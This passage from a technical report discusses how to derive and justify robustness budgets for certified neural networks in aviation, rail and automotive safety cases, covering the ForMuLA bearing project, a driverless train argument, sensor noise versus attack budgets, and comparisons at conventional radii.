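Some of this guidance is changing. The British standards body BSI lists the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 24029-2 as current, but ISO/IEC have drafted a third part on statistical methods, which could suit evidence such as failure probabilities estimated by sampling. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to apply the general framework to the rules for each field of aviation. ED-324/ARP6983,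 an aviation standard for machine learning, was still in development when Kirov presented it in *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* at a 2026 conference.

### The aircraft bearing in the ForMuLA project

In a joint project called ForMuLA, EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace tried out formal methods on a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. The project's April 2023 report, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, describes the result as concrete evidence that formal methods can help verify stability and robustness, but notes that the tools do not yet scale well enough.

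Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, notes that the same use case is a benchmark in the verification competition VNN-COMP. This is the Collins Aerospace benchmark mentioned earlier, which changes sensor readings by 5% to 40%. Its monotonicity problems check that the estimate moves in the right direction as a reading steadily rises or falls, and they used shifts of 5% to 20%. The benchmark's description does not derive these percentages from the sensors.

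A short calculation shows what such a derivation could look like. Suppose a vibration sensor has Gaussian noise of 1% of the reading and a calibration error of at most 3%, and the network uses 16 of its readings. If the developer accepts one estimate in a million with a reading outside its limit, the union bound gives 5.4 standard deviations. The range is then

5.4 × 1% + 3% = 8.4%

A certified radius of 5% would be too small for this sensor, and one of 40% would be almost five times as large as necessary. The calibration error shifts all 16 readings together, so the developer could make the perturbation set smaller by treating that error as one shared parameter.

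A percentage can also be the wrong unit for the radius. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) illustrates local stability with a box that extends 5% of the input's value around it. If a sensor's noise has a constant standard deviation of 0.5 units, the box extends ten standard deviations from a reading of 100 but only 0.4 from a reading of 4, so most repeated readings at the lower level would fall outside it. Cameras have a similar problem in dark areas, where dark noise remains even as the signal approaches zero.

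Cofer recommends that aviation start with networks that take a few sensor readings, each with a defined minimum and maximum, rather than images. He argues that perception is one of the strengths of neural networks but also the hardest area to verify, because the networks are large and the requirements are difficult to state. It makes sense to derive perturbation budgets in the same order. An engineer can often derive the range for a vibration sensor from a data sheet and a few tests, whereas a camera's noise also depends on brightness and image processing.

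### The driverless train

Schnitzer and colleagues work through part of a safety argument for a driverless regional train. In their example, a network marks the pixels that show the track in each camera image. They begin with a list of known weaknesses of AI, break each weakness into goals, and give every goal a requirement that reviewers can judge as met or not met.

The robustness requirements separate attacks from natural disturbances. For attacks, they require a written argument that the train does not need to be robust to them, approved by a team with expertise in safety, AI and the application. The train's risk analysis had rated it extremely unlikely that someone would create adversarial images to take control of the system.

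For natural disturbances, the developer takes a list of conditions from the operational design domain. It includes sensor noise, difficult lighting, dust and droplets, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric changes. The developer alters real images to imitate each condition i and measures the network's performance on them. The requirement is

performance under condition i ≥ threshold i, for every i

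The team sets each threshold in advance, according to how likely and how severe the condition is.

This separation prevents a developer from presenting one set of certificates as evidence about both noise and attacks. But the thresholds apply to the network's performance, not to the size of the disturbance, which the case study does not give. Suppose the train may operate in fog with a visibility of 100 m, but the developer's altered images show a visibility of 500 m. The network could then meet the threshold without being tested on the fog it has to handle. A measured parameter range would prevent this.

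Schnitzer and colleagues ask developers to show that artificial images are realistic. The network must perform similarly on real and artificial images, and its neurons must respond similarly to both. These checks could reveal fog that looks wrong, but they might miss fog that is too thin, because the real images might also show thin fog.

The performance measure can also hide failures. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest the mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true track by the total area they cover, then averages the result over all images. If 95 images score 0.94 and 5 score 0.14, the mean is 0.90. A threshold of 0.90 would accept this network even though it practically loses the track in one image out of 20. A minimum score for each image would expose the problem, as would certificates that limit how far the predicted track can change.

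Their final robustness requirement is to search for conditions that nobody listed. A measured budget needs the same search, because engineers measure only the disturbances they have thought of.

### Public safety cases for automated vehicles

Published automotive safety cases give outsiders little to check. Loba and colleagues find that manufacturers' safety reports often only imply their argument. The vehicle developer Aurora has published a structured argument without the evidence for its claims. A developer may have measured the noise behind a radius and kept the results internal. To judge the radius from a public safety case, readers would need at least the measured noise, the number of cameras and the coverage.

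### Noise budgets and attack budgets

The sample argument makes a claim about sensor noise, so camera noise matters to the choice of 2/255, even though researchers developed certificates to defend against attackers. The developer could instead claim that "the classifier withstands attacks", but would then need evidence about what attackers can do.

An attacker's options depend mainly on what he or she can reach:

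| Access | Possible changes | Evidence for the budget |
|---|---|---|
| The sign | Stickers or paint of any colour | Largest alteration that would go unreported, trials with printed stickers |
| The light that reaches the camera | Added brightness or projected patterns | Power and distance of available light sources |
| The data between camera and network | Any value by any amount | Security analysis of the vehicle's electronics |

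Suppose someone puts a sticker 10 cm wide on a sign 60 cm wide. In a 30 by 30 pixel image of the sign, the sticker covers 5 by 5 pixels and can change their values by 200 levels or more. A change that large falls outside both an L-infinity set of radius 2/255 and the noise budget of 7.8/255. A suitable perturbation set would let the pixels in any one of the 676 possible 5 by 5 blocks take any value, while the other pixels change only by noise.

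An attacker who can alter the data directly has no reason to stop at 2 levels unless the car detects larger changes. If the developer relies on such a detector, the evidence for the radius has to come from tests of that detector.

A certificate that covers the noise budget also stops any attack within that budget, but an attacker may exceed it. An attack budget also needs regular review because attackers, unlike sensor noise, can react to new defences.

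The decision to leave out attacks does not necessarily carry over from the train to a car. Anyone can put a sticker on a road sign, so a car developer would find it harder to argue that attacks are negligible. Schnitzer and colleagues also mention that researchers still dispute the benefit of testing and hardening networks against such attacks, which is a reason to doubt those measures but does not make an attack less likely.

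### Conventional radii for comparing networks

A conventional radius is still useful when nobody claims that it describes a sensor. If every research group used the noise of its own camera, their results would be hard to compare. With a common radius, they can test whether a new training method or verifier is better than an older one without measuring sensor noise. The verification competition works this way, giving every tool the same networks, perturbation sets and time limits.

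The 2022 ISO/IEC draft permits such comparisons but, to make them fair, requires that the networks perform the same task and that the developer apply the same criterion over the same domain with the same objective. Comparing one network at 2/255 with another at 8/255 would break these conditions.

Even a fair comparison can favor the wrong network for a particular car. In the invented example above, network A has more certificates at 2/255 and network B has more at 8/255. If researchers publish only these two results and a car's camera needs 5/255, the developer cannot tell which network is better without running the verifier again at that radius. Researchers can reduce this problem by publishing the certified share at many radii.
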